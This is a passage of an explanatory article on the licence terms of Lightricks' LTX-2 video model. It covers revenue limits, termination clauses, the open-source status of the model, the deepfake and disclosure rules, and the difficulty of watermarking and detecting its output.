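The licence also ends automatically if the user sues anyone for infringement over LTX-2 or its output. For example, if the freelancer sued another LTX-2 user for generating a close copy of one of the freelancer's films, the freelancer would lose the right to use LTX-2, even though Lightricks isn't involved in the case.

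Lightricks' *Open RAIL-M License* (2025), which covered a March 2025 version of LTX-Video, gave perpetual and irrevocable copyright permission, whereas the permission for LTX-2 is neither perpetual nor irrevocable. Lightricks' *LTXV Open Weights License* (2025), dated 17 April, already included the $10 million limit.

Disputes go to a single arbitrator in New York under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce. Another clause gives New York's courts exclusive jurisdiction, though perhaps only to enforce the arbitrator's decision. The loser pays the winner's reasonable legal fees, and users give up the right to join a class action. A freelancer in another country would find it expensive to challenge Lightricks, even with a good case.

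### The second licence text and the later versions

Lightricks published another licence, *LTX-2 Open Weights License 0.X* (2026), with the same date, revenue limit, damages and 20 restrictions. The company added it to the model's Hugging Face page (Lightricks, *Upload license file in txt format*). The licence covers versions released since 23 October 2025, when LTX-2 was available only as a hosted service.

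The two texts differ slightly on code. Under the Community License, anyone who passes on only Lightricks' scripts must also pass on the use restrictions, because the definition of LTX-2 includes code. The 0.X text exempts this case. The model card names the Community License, so that is the safer one to follow.

| Version | Licence | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| LTX-2 | LTX-2 Community License | – |
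| LTX-2.3 | LTX-2 Community License | The current text counts 50% ownership as control |
| LTX-2.5 | LTX-2.x Community License | Passing on fine-tuned models may require payment |

LTX-2.3 is under the LTX-2 Community License. Lightricks' *LTX-2.3 FP8 Model Card* names that licence, and the licence file for LTX-2.3 contains its text. The model has been wrongly reported to be under Apache 2.0, the permissive licence that Wan2.2 uses.

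LTX-2.5 has a new licence. According to its model card, commercial use is still free below a revenue limit, and affiliated companies' revenue still counts towards that limit. LTX's licensing page gives the limit as $10 million. The card also includes a warning that the "transfer of fine-tunes may require a paid license", so people who sell LoRAs or make them for clients should check the new terms before moving from LTX-2.3.

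Downloading LTX-2.5 also has a cost in privacy. Users have to share their contact details and agree to receive offers, including personalised advertisements.

### Is LTX-2 open source?

The Open Source Initiative defines open source separately for software and for AI. The older software definition bans discrimination against people, groups or fields of work. The AI definition, from 2024, requires that people can use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose without asking permission. Developers must also release the complete code for training and running the system, along with enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent one.

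| Requirement | Does LTX-2 meet it? |
|---|---|
| Anyone can use it | No, because large companies must pay and competitors need permission |
| People can use it for any purpose | No, because of the 20 restrictions |
| People can study and modify it | Yes |
| The parameters are available | Yes, but under a restrictive licence |
| The complete training code is available | Apparently not, since the model card lists only the trainer |
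| The data is described in detail | No |

LTX-2 therefore isn't open source under either definition. The revenue limit alone rules it out, so publishing more code or data wouldn't change that.

It is less clear whether the Initiative would approve the clause about lawsuits. In August 2026, its reviewers debated whether to approve another licence that ends when a user sues over copyright. In *For Approval*, Dolan (2026) argued on behalf of the Linux Foundation that the Initiative had already approved a comparable clause in a licence from the library organisation OCLC. LTX-2's clause might have more trouble winning approval because it covers lawsuits against anyone over the model or its output.

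The European Open Source AI Index, which wrongly describes LTX-Video as a model by Alibaba Cloud, found no explicit description of that model's data sources. The LTX-2 paper doesn't list the data sources for LTX-2 either. ScanCode LicenseDB, a database for identifying software licences, puts the LTX-2 licence in its "Proprietary Free" category.

Lightricks sometimes describes LTX-2 more accurately. In a press release, LTX called it "an open-weights model with commercial licensing".

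The company still has a strong case for releasing the weights. Johnson argues that AI models are disappearing behind paid APIs, and that researchers and developers will find uses for an open model that its makers didn't expect. Dahan and colleagues have already built ID-LoRA on LTX-2's weights, and Zhou and colleagues have used them to measure the model's faults. According to LTX, people downloaded the model three million times in the first month. That shows a lot of interest, though one person can download it several times.

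Having the weights also protects users from changes to the hosted service. LTX announced that from 15 July 2026, requests for LTX-2 would automatically go to LTX-2.3 at the old price. Most customers probably welcomed the better model, but someone halfway through a series of matching clips may have wanted the old one, and only the downloaded weights guaranteed continued access to it.

The revenue limit may help make these releases possible. Training is expensive, and a fully open licence would let the largest companies use the model for free. Alibaba released Wan2.2 under such a licence and then kept its later models closed. For most users, a restricted model they can download is more useful than a closed one.

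### Deepfakes and disclosure

The licence bans impersonating people without their consent, including through deepfakes. Users also have to disclose clearly that a machine made the content. If the woman at the bus stop had a real actor's face and voice, the freelancer would need the actor's consent and would still have to label the advertisement.

Lightricks doesn't specify what counts as consent or who can give it for someone who has died. It also doesn't specify what the label should look like, so a caption might be enough. The duty to disclose applies to all content, including an obvious cartoon.

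These rules matter because LoRAs have made it easy to copy someone's face and voice. Lightricks warns in the model card that LTX-2 may generate inappropriate or offensive content. Neither the card nor the LTX-2 paper describes a filter to prevent this.

The rules are difficult to enforce because Lightricks can't check what people generate on their own computers. It will usually learn of misuse only after someone publishes a clip and another person reports it. A company that hosts a model, by contrast, can check prompts, refuse uploaded pictures and close accounts. OpenAI, for example, rejected pictures of faces in Sora's API.

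Under the licence, Lightricks reserves the right to restrict use that breaks the rules, "remotely or otherwise", and to change the model's output through updates. It could do this on its own servers, and perhaps in programs such as LTX Desktop that connect to the internet, but it has no obvious way to do so with weights on an offline computer. LTX advertises "fully air-gapped" installations, which have no outside connection, to companies that pay for a licence.

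The penalties are also uneven, since the damages of twice the fee apply only to large companies that use LTX-2 commercially without paying. If someone makes a deepfake, Lightricks can end the licence and bring a claim, but it first has to find out who made it. The person in the deepfake isn't a party to the licence and would probably have to rely on their own country's laws, such as those on privacy or defamation.

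The licence's commercial terms are likely to work much better than its rules against misuse. Large companies have lawyers who read licences, and they have money to lose. LTX writes that legal and security reviews hold back companies' use of AI video more than scepticism about the technology does. But somebody who makes a deepfake under a false name has little reason to read the licence.

### Watermarks, detection and known incidents

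HaCohen and colleagues don't describe a watermark in LTX-2, meaning a signal hidden in a picture or soundtrack that software can later find. They write that responsible use requires "clear disclosure of synthetic origin", but leave ways of verifying and tracing clips to future work.

A watermark would be easier to guarantee on a hosted service, where the company controls every step, than with downloaded weights, where it would partly depend on the user's cooperation. It could still help honest users prove that they had labelled their work.

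Without a watermark, people have to look for traces that the model leaves by accident. One clue is that LTX-2's soundtracks lack high frequencies. But many real recordings lack them too, especially after a website has compressed the audio, and the new vocoder in LTX-2.3 fills in the missing frequencies. A detector would need retesting with each version, particularly LTX-2.5, because its new video decoder probably leaves different traces.

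Even an accurate detector can be misleading when most clips are real. Suppose a detector catches 95% of LTX-2 clips and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If 100 of 10,000 clips on a website came from LTX-2, the detector would flag 95 of them and 495 others. About 84% of its warnings would be wrong, so the website couldn't safely remove clips based on a warning alone.

HaCohen and colleagues acknowledge that people could use LTX-2 to make deceptive or manipulative videos, but they don't describe any actual cases. Such cases would be hard to count because Lightricks has no record of clips made on home computers, and a deceptive clip online may not contain anything that identifies the model that made it. A low number of reported incidents would therefore be weak evidence that misuse is rare.
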